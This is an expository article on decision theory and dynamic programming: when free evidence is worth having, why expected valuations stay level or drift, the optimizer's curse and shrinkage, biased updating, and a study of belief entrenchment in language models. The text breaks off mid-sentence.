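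Good's proof also assumes that the possible observations exclude one another and that the agent can tell which one it has made. Ahmed and Salow question this with a clock that has 60 unmarked positions. Someone who glances at it can narrow the hand down to three neighbouring positions. The true position is always the middle one, but she can't tell that. If the hand is at 53, she is left with 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even. She then gives "even" a probability of two thirds and will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the number is even. If the number is even, she is left with two odd numbers and buys the matching bet on "odd", so she loses either way. Critics reply that people can always tell what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow need only show that this reply is open to dispute, because then "look before you leap" is not a truism even when looking is free.

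The agent's choice must also have no bearing on which state of the world is actual. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that this condition can fail in games, and extra information may then lower expected utility. The condition also matters for evidential decision theory, which treats an act as good if it would be a sign of good outcomes. Skyrms considers a variant of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box only if she predicted that you would take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000. She offers you a free look inside. Whatever you see, you will take both boxes, and taking both is a sign that the opaque box is empty. A follower of evidential decision theory therefore refuses to look.

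### Buchak's objection

The theorem also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. Lara Buchak argues in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) that looking for more evidence before a decision is sometimes irrational as a means to one's ends, because the risk of misleading evidence can outweigh the possible gains. Buchak's theory of choice adds a risk function, r, to probability and utility, as Ahmed explains in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*. To value an option, the agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement in utility, weighted by r(p) instead of p, where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent gives less weight to improvements it might not get, so it is risk-averse.

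This can make free evidence unwelcome. Suppose the only survey available is right 65% of the time. For a driller who maximises expected utility, drilling is worth 44 after a favourable report and −4 after an unfavourable one. Surveying first is worth 22, so the survey is worth 2 to her.

Now suppose a second driller uses r(p) = p². Without the survey, she values drilling at −60 + 0.5² · 160 = −20, so she stays at home with 0. After a favourable report she would value it at −60 + 0.65² · 160 = 7.6, and she would drill. If she agrees to look, she therefore accepts a 17.5% chance of −60, a 50% chance of 0 and a 32.5% chance of 100. She values that prospect at

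−60 + 0.825² · 60 + 0.325² · 100 = −8.6

The plan to look is worth −8.6 to her beforehand. Since this is less than 0, she refuses the free survey, and she would give up as much as 8.6 to avoid hearing the report. Her valuations also break the conservation property, because her valuation beforehand is not the average of her possible valuations after the report, which are 7.6 and 0 and average 3.8.

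This result depends on her foreseeing that a favourable report will change her mind. If she could read the survey and stick to a decision not to drill, it would do her no harm. Ahmed and Salow note that some theorists think a rational agent can stick to such a plan, in which case the counterexample fails.

Whether her attitude to risk is rational is a separate dispute. Many people share the pattern of choices known as the Allais paradox. They prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No assignment of utilities makes both choices maximise expected utility, and Ahmed and Salow show that people who choose this way will want to avoid free evidence in at least one of the two cases. Critics object that a bookmaker could charge such people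 for keeping them ignorant. Defenders answer that real bookmakers don't know anyone's preferences that well, and that people would avoid a bookmaker who did.

Buchak suggests that refusing free evidence seems odd because it violates the standards for belief, even when it is a sensible choice. Campbell-Moore and Salow reject this explanation in *Avoiding risk and avoiding evidence*. They argue that if her kind of risk-avoidance is rational, it also applies to the risk of becoming less accurate, so avoiding evidence can be commendable even for someone who cares only about accurate beliefs.

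## Acting over time: rewards received, discounting and mistakes

The driller receives all her utility when the drill reaches its target, but many agents receive theirs in instalments. A shop makes a profit or a loss every day, and a program learning to play a game may score points throughout. The utility that such an agent expects from the future can rise or fall predictably even if its beliefs are coherent. The quantity that stays the same on average is the sum of what the agent has already received and what it still expects to receive.

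### States, rewards and discounting

Blackwell's *Discrete Dynamic Programming* describes the standard model. At each step, say once a day, an agent observes the state of a system and chooses an action. It receives an immediate income, and the system moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. Most writers now call the income a reward, r(s, a), where s is the state and a is the action. The state must include everything relevant to the future, so the driller's state would include the survey report once she has read it.

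The model also has a discount factor, γ, which makes later rewards count for less. A reward of 1 that arrives n steps from now is worth γⁿ today. If γ is 1, there is no discounting. The agent's utility for a whole history is the discounted sum of its rewards:

U = r₀ + γ · r₁ + γ² · r₂ + …

Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy, whereas adding a constant to every utility never does. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros, 2009) studies an agent that has to reach a target without first entering a forbidden region, as an aircraft has to reach its destination without a collision. If the agent gets 1 for reaching the target, −1 for entering the forbidden region and 0 for each step in between, its best policy is the one most likely to reach the target. If 1 is added to every reward, the agent gets 2 for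 reaching the target, 0 for entering the forbidden region and 1 for each step in between, so it does better by staying in between for as long as it can.

### The running total

Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 is certain to receive a reward of 100 in five steps. At the start, the reward is worth 0.9⁵ · 100, or about 59.0. One step later it is four steps away, so it is worth about 65.6. The agent knows in advance that this value will keep rising until it reaches 100, then drop to 0 once the reward has arrived.

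The rise occurs because each figure uses a different starting date for the discounting. The figure of 65.6 is a value as of step 1, and a value as of step 1 counts for only 0.9 as much at step 0. Discounting every figure back to the start removes the rise:

| Step | Reward received | Value of what remains | Total, discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 65.6 | 59.0 |
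| 2 | 0 | 72.9 | 59.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 81 | 59.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 90 | 59.0 |
| 5, before the reward | 0 | 100 | 59.0 |
| 5, after the reward | 100 | 0 | 59.0 |

The last column is the running total: the reward already received plus the expected reward still to come, all discounted to the same starting date. In symbols,

Mₜ = r₀ + γ · r₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹ · rₜ₋₁ + γᵗ · V(sₜ)

where V(sₜ) is the value of what remains under the agent's policy. At time t the agent already knows the earlier rewards, and the last term is what it expects from the rest. The running total is therefore the expected utility of the whole history, E[U | hₜ]. If the policy is fixed and the expected sum is finite, the law of iterated expectations applies as before:

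E[Mₜ₊₁ | hₜ] = Mₜ

The change from one step to the next is

Mₜ₊₁ − Mₜ = γᵗ · (rₜ + γ · V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ))

and the expression in brackets, which researchers call the prediction error, averages to zero.

The value of the remaining rewards does not have this property, even without discounting. If an agent will receive three payments of 10, the remaining value falls from 30 to 20, then 10, then 0, while the sum of rewards received and remaining stays at 30. If an agent has to pay 5 now to receive 15 later, the remaining value rises from 10 to 15 as soon as it pays. If rewards are never negative, the remaining value, discounted to the start, can only stay level or fall on average. It falls because the agent is collecting its rewards, so it may fall fastest for an agent with an excellent policy.

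We can also read discounting as a risk that everything ends. Chatterjee and colleagues show that the discounted problem is equivalent to an undiscounted one in which the process has a fixed chance of stopping after each step, whatever the agent does. A discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to a 10% chance of stopping. On this reading, the reward of 100 is worth 59.0 at the start because that is the agent's percentage chance of lasting long enough to receive it. After one step the value is either 65.6 or 0, and

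0.9 · 65.6 + 0.1 · 0 = 59.0

The agent is now in the position of the merchant with a ship at sea, whose valuation rose with each safe day. The column of rising values includes only the histories in which the process has not yet stopped.

### The Bellman equation

So far V has been the value of whatever policy the agent follows. To measure mistakes we need a different yardstick, the optimal value function V*. For each state s, V*(s) is the highest expected discounted reward available from that state onward. (If no policy reaches a highest figure, V*(s) is the limit that the policies approach.)

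Richard Bellman, who developed dynamic programming in the 1950s, observed that whatever an agent's first decision, the rest of an optimal policy must be optimal for the state that the first decision leads to. We can therefore find the best first action by assuming that the agent will act optimally afterwards. This gives the Bellman equation:

V*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V*(s′) ]

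The sum runs over the possible next states s′. Each action's score is its immediate reward plus the discounted average of the optimal values of the states it may lead to, and V*(s) is the highest score.

If the process has a last step, we can solve the equation by working backwards, as Piunovskiy (2009) sets out in *When Bellman's Principle Fails*. The values at the last step are the final payoffs, and they determine the values one step earlier, and so on back to the start. For the driller with a free survey and no contract, the optimal value is again 68 after a favourable report, 0 after an unfavourable one and 34 before the report.

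### What a mistake costs

Suppose an agent that doesn't discount has two options. The first gives a reward of 10 now and then either 0 or 20, depending on a fair coin flip. The second gives 12 now and nothing afterwards. The first has an expected total reward of 10 + 10 = 20, so V* is 20 at the start.

If the agent takes the first option, it receives 10 and expects 10 more. Its expected future reward has halved, but its running total is still 20. After the flip, the running total is either 10 or 30, which averages 20. If the agent takes the second option, it receives 12 and expects nothing more, so its running total falls from 20 to 12.

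An agent that takes the first option and loses the flip ends with 10, which is less than 12. This is bad luck, because its running total fell by 10 but had an equal chance of rising by 10. Taking the 12 is a mistake, because it lowers the total by 8 with no chance of a rise to balance the fall.

We see the fall of 8 only because we are measuring by optimal values. An agent that had planned to take the 12 would value its plan at 12, and that value would not change when it carried out the plan. The conservation property holds for the value of any fixed policy, good or bad, so to detect mistakes we have to use V* instead of V in the running total.

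With that change, the running total is a supermartingale under every policy: its expected next value is at most its present value. To prove this, write Rₜ for the discounted rewards received before time t, so that Mₜ = Rₜ + γᵗ · V*(sₜ). If the agent takes action a in state s at time t, then

E[Mₜ₊₁ | hₜ, a] = Rₜ + γᵗ · [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V*(s′) ]

The expression in square brackets is the action's score in the Bellman equation. It can't exceed V*(s), because V*(s) is the highest score of any action. Therefore

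E[Mₜ₊₁ | hₜ, a] ≤ Rₜ + γᵗ · V*(s) = Mₜ

The two sides are equal exactly when the action has the highest score, and such an action is said to conserve V*. The running total is therefore a martingale if the agent takes only actions that conserve V*, and it falls on average if there is any chance that the agent takes an action that doesn't.

The size of the drift follows from the same formula. Define the cost of an action as

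C(s, a) = V*(s) − [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V*(s′) ]

This is 0 for an action that conserves V* and positive for any other. An action taken at time t lowers the expected running total by γᵗ · C(s, a), so with a discount factor of 0.9, a mistake that costs 8 when the agent makes it five steps from now costs about 4.7 from today's standpoint. Adding up the first n steps gives

V*(s₀) − E[Mₙ] = E[ C(s₀, a₀) + γ · C(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹ · C(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) ]

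The left side is the total expected fall in the running total, and the right side is the total expected loss from the agent's mistakes.

The driller's case illustrates this. Suppose she has the free survey and could walk away, but she drills regardless of the report. Her running total starts at 34. A favourable report raises it to 68, and deciding to drill leaves it there. An unfavourable report lowers it to 0, and deciding to drill is a mistake that lowers it to −28. She makes this mistake with probability 0.5, so it reduces her expected total by 14, from the 34 she could have expected to the 20 that drilling regardless is worth.

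If she strikes oil after the unfavourable report, her running total jumps from −28 to 100, but drilling was still a mistake. The jump was luck, because the 0.2 chance of rising by 128 balances the 0.8 chance of falling by another 32. Every change in the running total divides in this way into luck, which averages to zero, and the loss from mistakes, which never raises the total. Doob proved that such a division exists for a very wide class of random sequences and that it is unique.

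The supermartingale result also holds when utility is not a sum of rewards. Groenewegen (1981), in *Characterization of Optimal Strategies in Dynamic Games*, proves it for any utility function over whole histories, under some technical conditions. In his version, the highest expected utility a player can hope for now is at least the average of the highest he can hope for after his next step.

Finite expected values matter here, as they did for the original conservation property. In one of Piunovskiy's examples, an early stage has an infinite expected gain, and the last decision is between gaining 1 and gaining 2. The expected total is infinite either way, so a policy that takes the 1 counts as optimal even though taking the 2 is better.

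### Thrifty and equalizing policies

A policy can make no mistakes and still not be optimal. Suppose an agent that doesn't discount can claim a prize of 100 on any day. Waiting a day isn't a mistake, because the prize will still be there and the optimal value V* stays at 100. An agent that waits every day therefore never makes a mistake, but it also never receives anything, even though its running total stays at 100.

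Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage dealt with this problem in their 1965 book, *How to Gamble If You Must*. They showed that an optimal strategy has to be both thrifty and equalizing. *On the Dubins and Savage Characterization of Optimal Strategies* (Sudderth, 1972) restates their result in more standard probability theory.

A policy is thrifty if its expected running total, measured by optimal values, never falls. By the proof above, this means that every action it has a positive chance of taking conserves V*. Many authors call such a policy "conserving". Groenewegen explains that the term means "no irrecoverable loss can be expected at any step".

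A policy is equalizing if the agent eventually collects what its running total credits it with. The lecture notes *Thirfty and equalizing policies* (2023) give the condition for discounted rewards that are never negative. The optimal value of what remains, discounted to the start, must shrink to zero on average:

γᵗ · E[V*(sₜ)] → 0 as t grows

To see why optimality requires both, let Λ be the figure that the expected running total approaches as time goes on. With non-negative rewards, this total can't rise and can't go below zero, so it must settle somewhere. If Vπ is what the policy actually earns on average, then

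V* − Vπ = (V* − Λ) + (Λ − Vπ)

The first bracket is the total value the agent loses through its mistakes. The second is the value that always remains available but that the agent never collects. Neither can be negative, so the policy is optimal only if both are zero. The first is zero when the policy is thrifty, and the second is zero when it is equalizing. For the agent that waits for ever, the first bracket is zero because no single step is a mistake, but the second is 100.

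Karatzas and Sudderth (2010) remark in *Two Characterizations of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* that this characterisation holds "in great generality". They connect it with two conditions that economists use to test a plan for spending and saving. The Euler equation balances a little more spending now against a little less later, and the transversality condition restricts what the plan leaves unused in the distant future.

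In many problems we can ignore the second requirement. If rewards stay between 0 and 100 and the discount factor is 0.9, no state can be worth more than 1,000. After a hundred steps, all the remaining rewards together are worth less than 0.03 when discounted to the start. Every policy is then equalizing, and an agent that avoids mistakes is optimal. *Martingale approach to stochastic differential games of control and stopping* (2008) covers a different setting where every strategy is also equalizing, so a strategy is optimal if and only if it is thrifty.

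Discounting also changes the case of the permanent prize. With a factor of 0.9, a prize of 100 claimed tomorrow is worth 90 today, so each day's delay is now a mistake that loses 10 at the time. An agent that waits for ever still earns nothing, but its mistakes now account for the whole shortfall, because the losses discounted to the start are 10 + 9 + 8.1 + …, which add up to 100.

The equalizing condition matters again in Chatterjee and colleagues' undiscounted problem of reaching a target safely, where the optimal value is the highest possible probability of success. If an aircraft could circle safely forever without reducing its chance of landing, doing so would be thrifty but not equalizing, because the aircraft would never land.

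If the process is certain to end, this cannot happen, and we can use conservation to calculate probabilities. Suppose a gambler starts with 3 and bets 1 at a time on a fair coin until she has 10 or nothing. One guess is that her chance of reaching 10 when she holds i is i/10. This is right at both ends, since it gives 1 at 10 and 0 at 0. It is also conserved, because the average of (i + 1)/10 and (i − 1)/10 is i/10. A theorem in a paper by Chatterjee and colleagues then guarantees that the guess is correct, so her chance of success is 0.3.

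### Putting a reward off for ever

A discount factor below 1 does not rule out endless postponement if rewards can grow without limit. Hordijk and Tijms (1972), in *A Counterexample in Discounted Dynamic Programming*, construct a case in which the growth exactly offsets the discounting. An agent moves through states numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In each state it can stop and collect a reward, or it can wait, receive nothing and move to the next state. In state i the reward for stopping is

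(1 − 1/i) · γ⁻ⁱ

If the discount factor is 0.9 and rewards are scaled so that the optimal value in state 1 is 100, stopping in state 1 gives a reward of 0. Stopping in state 2 gives about 55.6, which is worth 50 when discounted to the start. Stopping in state 10 gives about 232, worth 90, and stopping in state 100 gives about 3.35 million, worth 99. The discounted reward for stopping in state i is 100 · (1 − 1/i), which approaches 100 but never reaches it.

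Waiting conserves the optimal value in every state, because the next state's optimal value is higher by exactly enough to offset discounting. Stopping always loses some of that value. An agent that stops in state 10 makes a mistake that loses 10, valued from the start, but it leaves nothing uncollected. An agent that waits forever makes no mistakes but leaves all 100 uncollected. Choosing at random when to stop gives an average of values that are all below 100, so it also falls short of 100. No policy both avoids mistakes (is thrifty) and leaves nothing uncollected (is equalizing), so there is no optimal policy.

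The agent can still come as close as it likes to 100 by committing to stop in some distant state. Sudderth gives conditions for a strategy to come within a chosen margin of the best, a question that Dubins and Savage had not considered. Stopping in state 100 is enough for a margin of 1. But if the agent reconsiders when it gets there, waiting one more step will still look better than stopping, as it did in every earlier state.

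## When a valuation does drift in a predictable direction

The proof that a valuation does not drift assumes that the agent has a fixed utility function and a finite expected utility, that it updates by conditioning, and that possible observations are weighted by the agent's own probabilities. When one of these assumptions fails, the valuation may rise or fall on average.

### An observer who knows more

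Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and an agent will receive 100 if a later toss lands heads. The agent doesn't know the coin's bias and considers every bias equally likely, so it gives heads a probability of 0.5 and values the prize at 50. It can watch some practice tosses first. After k heads in n tosses, conditioning gives heads a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2), so the first toss moves the valuation to 66.7 if it lands heads and 33.3 if it lands tails.

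The agent thinks these moves are equally likely, so it expects no change on average. An observer who knows the coin's bias expects the valuation to rise to 0.7 · 66.7 + 0.3 · 33.3 = 56.7 after one toss, 66.7 after ten, and 69.6 after a hundred. The valuation rises more slowly as the agent learns and levels off near 70.

If the agent is certain that the coin is fair, it never learns, so the drift doesn't slow. Suppose it receives 1 for each head in a hundred tosses. It values the whole series at 50 at first, but the observer expects that valuation to rise by 0.2 with every toss and end at 70.

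This doesn't show that the agent reasons badly. If coins vary in the way it supposes, it will meet a coin with a 30% chance of heads as often as one with a 70% chance, and the rises and falls will cancel over many coins. If the drift remains after averaging over many independent coins, the agent was wrong about how the coins vary or was not updating by conditioning.

### Choosing the highest of several estimates

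Now suppose a driller has to choose between three sites, each with a true value of 20. A site's true value is the expected utility she would calculate for it if she had unlimited time and money. She has only a rough estimate for each site, and the errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. She picks the site with the highest estimate, which averages about 28.5, so when she studies that site properly, her valuation falls by about 8.5 on average.

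Smith and Winkler (2006) introduced and named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but by picking the highest, the driller tends to pick the one with the largest upward error.

The figure of 0.85 standard deviations is the average value of the highest of three independent normal errors. The gap between two such errors averages 2/√π, or about 1.13 standard deviations. Three errors form three pairs, whose gaps always add up to twice the distance from the lowest error to the highest. That distance therefore averages 3 · 1.13 / 2 = 1.69. By symmetry, the highest error averages half of this, or 0.85. With thirty equally good options, the overestimate is about two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

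The overestimate is smaller if one option really is better than the others. The original paper greatly overstated how fast it shrinks, because of a simulation error that Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 first reported. The decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time in that case, so a choice can be correct even if its value falls short of the estimate.

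Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, trace the bias to the fact that the maximum is a convex function:

E[max(estimates)] ≥ max(true values)

Good's theorem rests on the same inequality, but there each option's figure is already its expected utility given the evidence, so a higher maximum means a better choice. The driller's raw estimates also contain errors, which raise the maximum without making any site better.

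"Unbiased" can mean two different things here:

- E[estimate | true value] = true value
- E[true value | estimate] = estimate

The driller's estimates satisfy only the first equation. The conservation property depends on the second, because she knows the estimates, but not the true values, when she chooses. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Smith and Winkler making this point, which they call "proper conditioning".

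### How shrinkage removes the bias

The remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and apply Bayes' rule to it. Suppose the true values of sites like these are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation τ, and an estimate y has an error with standard deviation s. *SAGE* (2026), which describes a method for improving the prompts given to language models, sets out the correction in an appendix. The expected true value given the estimate is a weighted average of y and m:

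b · y + (1 − b) · m, where b = τ² / (τ² + s²)

This is called shrinkage because it pulls every estimate towards the mean. A precise estimate moves only a little, whereas a very noisy one moves almost all the way to m. If the driller knows that all the sites have the same value, τ is 0 and every adjusted estimate is 20.

Suppose instead that the sites differ, with m = 20 and τ = 10, and that the errors again have a standard deviation of 10, so b is 0.5. The highest of three raw estimates averages 32, but the true value of that site averages 26. Choosing by the estimates gains the driller an average of 6 over choosing at random, but the raw estimate overstates the chosen site's value by 6 on average. Shrinkage lowers the 32 to 26, so she no longer expects to be disappointed. Her choice depends only on the estimates, which the adjusted figures already reflect, so learning which site came top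 gives her no further information.

Shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged if all the errors have the same spread, but otherwise it can change the decision. Another comment on the same essay describes nine boxes that each hold 45 coins. Each box's label shows 45 plus the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest label is 60. A tenth box is accurately labeled 50. Someone who trusts the labels takes the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins, when allowing for the noise would have led them to take the tenth box and get 50.

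If τ is too high, the chosen option will still disappoint on average, and if τ is too low, it will tend to do better than expected. One way to choose m and τ is to estimate both from a large set of similar results. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, do this for experiments at Meta, where teams tend to launch the product changes that tested best. They also vary the shrinkage with the characteristics of each experiment, which makes the method less sensitive to a bad prior. They report less bias than with existing methods, even when their modelling assumptions were substantially wrong.

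The best correction depends on what the manager wants to know. Berman and colleagues distinguish how far the winning estimate exceeds the winner's own true value from how far it exceeds the true value of the best option. The difference between the two is the regret, which is the loss from not choosing the best option. Suppose two treatments have true values of 5 and 4 and estimates of 4.5 and 6. The manager picks the second, whose estimate exceeds its own true value by 2 and the best true value by 1, so the regret is 1. In their simulations, no method was best for every purpose. The uncorrected estimates did best at minimising regret, because regret depends only on which option the manager picks. Corrections that reduce bias also tend to make estimates more variable, so a manager may no longer be able to tell whether the winner beats the current default.

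### Underreacting to evidence

An agent that doesn't update by conditioning can have a valuation that drifts, but the drift may not appear in the first move. Kovach (2021), in *Conservative Updating*, studies agents whose new belief is a mixture of the old belief and the correct one:

new belief = δ · old belief + (1 − δ) · correct belief

Suppose the driller under contract has a δ of 0.5. A favourable report should raise her estimated chance of oil from 0.5 to 0.8, but she raises it only to 0.65. After an unfavourable report, she lowers it to 0.35 instead of 0.2. Her valuation moves from 20 to either 44 or −4, which still average 20.

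Her valuation drifts predictably after the report, when she learns the truth. If the report was favourable, drilling is worth 68 on average, so her valuation tends to rise from 44 by an average of 24. If the report was unfavourable, her valuation falls by 24 on average. An agent that underreacts to evidence tends to revise its valuation in the same direction again, while one that overreacts tends to reverse its earlier revision.

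In Kovach's model, δ can also depend on what the agent observes. If the driller fully accepts favourable reports but only half accepts unfavourable ones, her valuation becomes 68 or −4, which averages 32, so she can expect a rise of 12 from a single report. Kovach links this to a documented tendency to respond more to good news than to bad. The same mechanism can produce confirmation bias, in which people give less weight to evidence against what they already believe. In one of his examples, an agent gives a claim a probability of 5/8, and a signal should move it to either 4/5 or 1/3. If the agent fully accepts the supporting signal but only half accepts the opposing one, its belief after the signal averages 0.68 instead of 0.625.

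### Distrusting the source

An agent can also seem to update incorrectly when it is taking into account a suspicion about its source. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, model someone who has a description of how a source produces its signals but isn't sure the description is true. She assigns some probability to an alternative account and applies Bayes' rule to the mixture.

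Suppose the driller under contract starts with a 0.9 chance of oil, so her valuation is 84. The survey is right 80% of the time, but she thinks there is an even chance that the firm tossed a coin to decide its report. She therefore treats the survey as right 65% of the time. A favourable report moves her chance of oil to 0.944 and her valuation to 91.0, and an unfavourable one moves them to 0.829 and 72.6.

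By her own probabilities, her valuation does not drift on average. She gives a favourable report a probability of 0.62, and 0.62 · 91.0 + 0.38 · 72.6 = 84. But if the survey is genuine and her starting belief is accurate, a favourable report comes 74% of the time, and her valuation averages 86.2. If she had started with a 0.1 chance of oil, her valuation would have fallen by 2.2 on average. Because she distrusts the survey, she therefore tends to move further towards whatever she already believed.

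Noor and Yang prove that, with two states and two signals, the average drift takes one of three forms, provided that no signal moves the agent in the wrong direction:

- **Confirmation:** If the real source is more accurate than the alternative in both states, strong beliefs become stronger on average.
- **Neglect of the starting belief:** If the real source is less accurate in both states, strong beliefs move back towards the middle. If the driller suspected that the firm secretly had a perfect survey, her valuation would fall from 84 to 77.8 on average.
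- **Bias towards one state:** If the real source gives one signal more often than the alternative whatever the state, beliefs drift towards the state that signal supports. Their example is a student with an encouraging adviser, who praises good and bad research alike more often than the student suspects.

The amount of distrust affects how large the drift is but not which form it takes.

We can distinguish distrust from many other departures from Bayes' rule by making a signal rarer. If a signal becomes half as likely in every state, it remains equally good evidence about the state, so a trusting agent responds to it as before. A distrustful agent may respond differently, because a surprising signal makes it doubt the source. Noor and Yang compare a text message asking for money from a relative with one from an acquaintance. The acquaintance's message is more likely to seem like a scam, because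 acquaintances rarely ask for money.

### Language models that become more entrenched

*Martingale Score*, a December 2025 study, tested whether language models' beliefs move further in the direction they already lean. The six models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. They answered three kinds of questions:

- forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket
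- disputed questions of value from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView
- whether a machine learning conference accepted a paper, given its abstract and reviews

The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. They did this with no special instructions, with instructions to think critically, or with instructions to stick to their initial view. GPT-4o read each stage of the reasoning and scored how strongly it expressed a belief, from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted a straight line to the changes in belief:

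change in belief = M · earlier belief + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score, which should be zero on average for a coherent reasoner. A positive score means higher beliefs tend to rise more, or fall less, than lower ones.

With step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and type of question. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for questions of value. If one forecast starts 0.5 higher than another, a score of 0.037 implies that its change at each step is about 0.02 higher, and a chain of reasoning can have many steps. Instructions to think critically barely changed the average score, which was 0.072 with them and 0.075 with no instructions. Debate seemed to help with forecasting, where 12 of 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero. It did not remove the effect for paper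 reviews.

In forecasting, predictions tended to be less accurate when scores were further from zero. With step-by-step reasoning, a score of 0.04 corresponded to forecasts worse than always answering 50%. The researchers could not establish the same link for paper reviews, and suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy a standard.

The scores are based on another model's ratings, GPT-4o's, of the beliefs that the models expressed. These ratings correlated well with those of two human evaluators, but each human rated fewer than 200 beliefs. Random errors in the ratings would not explain the positive scores. If a rating of the earlier belief is too high by chance, the measured change is too low by the same amount, which pushes the slope below zero. But if GPT-4o consistently rated opening statements as more hesitant than they were, that could push the slope above zero. All six models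 date from 2024 or 2025, so the scores may not apply to later ones.

### Thinking without new evidence

The models in the study received no outside evidence while they reasoned, so their beliefs changed through thinking alone. The usual theory of conditioning doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that an agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, whereas a real agent has to work them out.

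For example, suppose an agent will receive 100 if 2⁶⁷ − 1 is a prime number. It gives this a 10% probability, so its valuation is 10. As it looks for factors, its valuation rises slightly each time a candidate fails to divide the number. Eventually it tries 193,707,721, which divides it, and the valuation drops to 0. This resembles the merchant's wait for his ship, except that the agent has observed nothing new about the world. By the axioms of probability, its valuation should have been 0 from the start.

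Limited thinking can also cause a steady upward drift. Suppose an agent is choosing a route, and each route it examines has a score equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If it values its position by the best route it has found, that value averages 50 after one route, 66.7 after two and 75 after three. An agent that knows it will examine three routes should value its plan at 75 from the start, just as the driller includes the value of a survey she knows is coming. If the scores are also noisy, the optimizer's curse adds a further rise, which later disappears.

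*Logical Induction* (Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) gives a partial answer to whether a limited reasoner can have anything like the conservation property. It treats the probability of a mathematical claim as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true. The reasoner sets new prices every day, and it is called a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

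Suppose the prices of some easily generated series of claims kept rising predictably after the reasoner first set them. A trader could buy the tickets early and sell them later, over and over, and so break the condition. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the gap between the current price and the reasoner's own expectation of a later price must therefore shrink to zero:

Eₙ[P_f(n)(φₙ)] − Pₙ(φₙ) → 0 as n grows

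Here φₙ is the claim considered on day n, Pₙ is its price on that day, and f(n) is a later day that the reasoner can identify efficiently. A similar result holds for the expected values of bounded quantities, including valuations that have a best and worst possible value.

The guarantee applies only in the long run. It doesn't limit the error for a particular claim on a particular day or the time the gap takes to become small. The algorithm in the paper is also far too slow to use in practice. A logical inductor may therefore drift predictably for a long time before it corrects itself.

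### When the expectation is infinite or undefined

If expected utility is not finite, even perfect conditioning can make a valuation seem to rise whatever the agent observes. The philosopher John Broome described a case of this in 1995. Someone fills two envelopes with amounts of 2ⁿ and 2ⁿ⁺¹, where n is 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the probability of each n is

2ⁿ / 3ⁿ⁺¹

You take one envelope at random and may swap it for the other. Assume that your utility equals the amount you receive.

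If you open your envelope and find 1, the other must contain 2. If you find any larger amount x, the other contains either 2x or x/2. The pair with 2x is only two thirds as likely as the pair with x/2, so the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. The expected amount in the other envelope is

0.4 · 2x + 0.6 · x/2 = 1.1x

So whatever amount you see, the other envelope looks at least 10% better. Yet before you open yours, nothing distinguishes the two envelopes, and you know that if you had opened the other one, you would have wanted to swap it for this one.

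We can see what goes wrong by limiting the game to the first ten pairs, so that the largest possible amount is 1,024. Swapping still looks good if you find any smaller amount. But if you find 1,024, the other envelope must contain 512, so swapping loses 512. This happens only 0.44% of the time, but it lowers the average gain from swapping over all games by 2.26, which exactly cancels the expected gain from all the other cases.

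If we allow more pairs, the largest amount becomes less likely, but the loss from swapping it grows faster than its probability shrinks. In the unlimited game there is no largest amount, so there is no such loss to balance the gains. The expected amount in each envelope is infinite, and the expected gain from swapping is undefined. Each pair contributes zero if we add up the possible gains and losses pair by pair, but every group contributes a gain if we group them by the amount in your envelope. The proof of the conservation property fails here because it needs the total to be the same however we group the terms.

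An expectation can be undefined even when we aren't comparing two infinite expectations. Wilkinson's *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026) discusses the Pasadena game, whose payoffs are all finite and alternate between gains and losses. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which we can make add up to any number by reordering its terms. Wilkinson argues that our evidence about humanity's distant future may support a distribution with the same problem, if we judge outcomes by their total moral value. The problem can't arise for an agent whose utilities have a highest and a lowest value.

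### Testing for drift

The most direct test is to collect many valuations and check whether something the agent already knew predicts the next change. The Martingale Score uses the agent's earlier belief as the predictor. To detect underreaction or overreaction, we can use the previous change instead. For a driller who moves only halfway, a rise of 24 predicts another rise of 24 on average.

Excess movement gives another test. For a belief that moves from p₀ to p₁, compare the squared move with the fall in uncertainty, p(1 − p). A little algebra shows that

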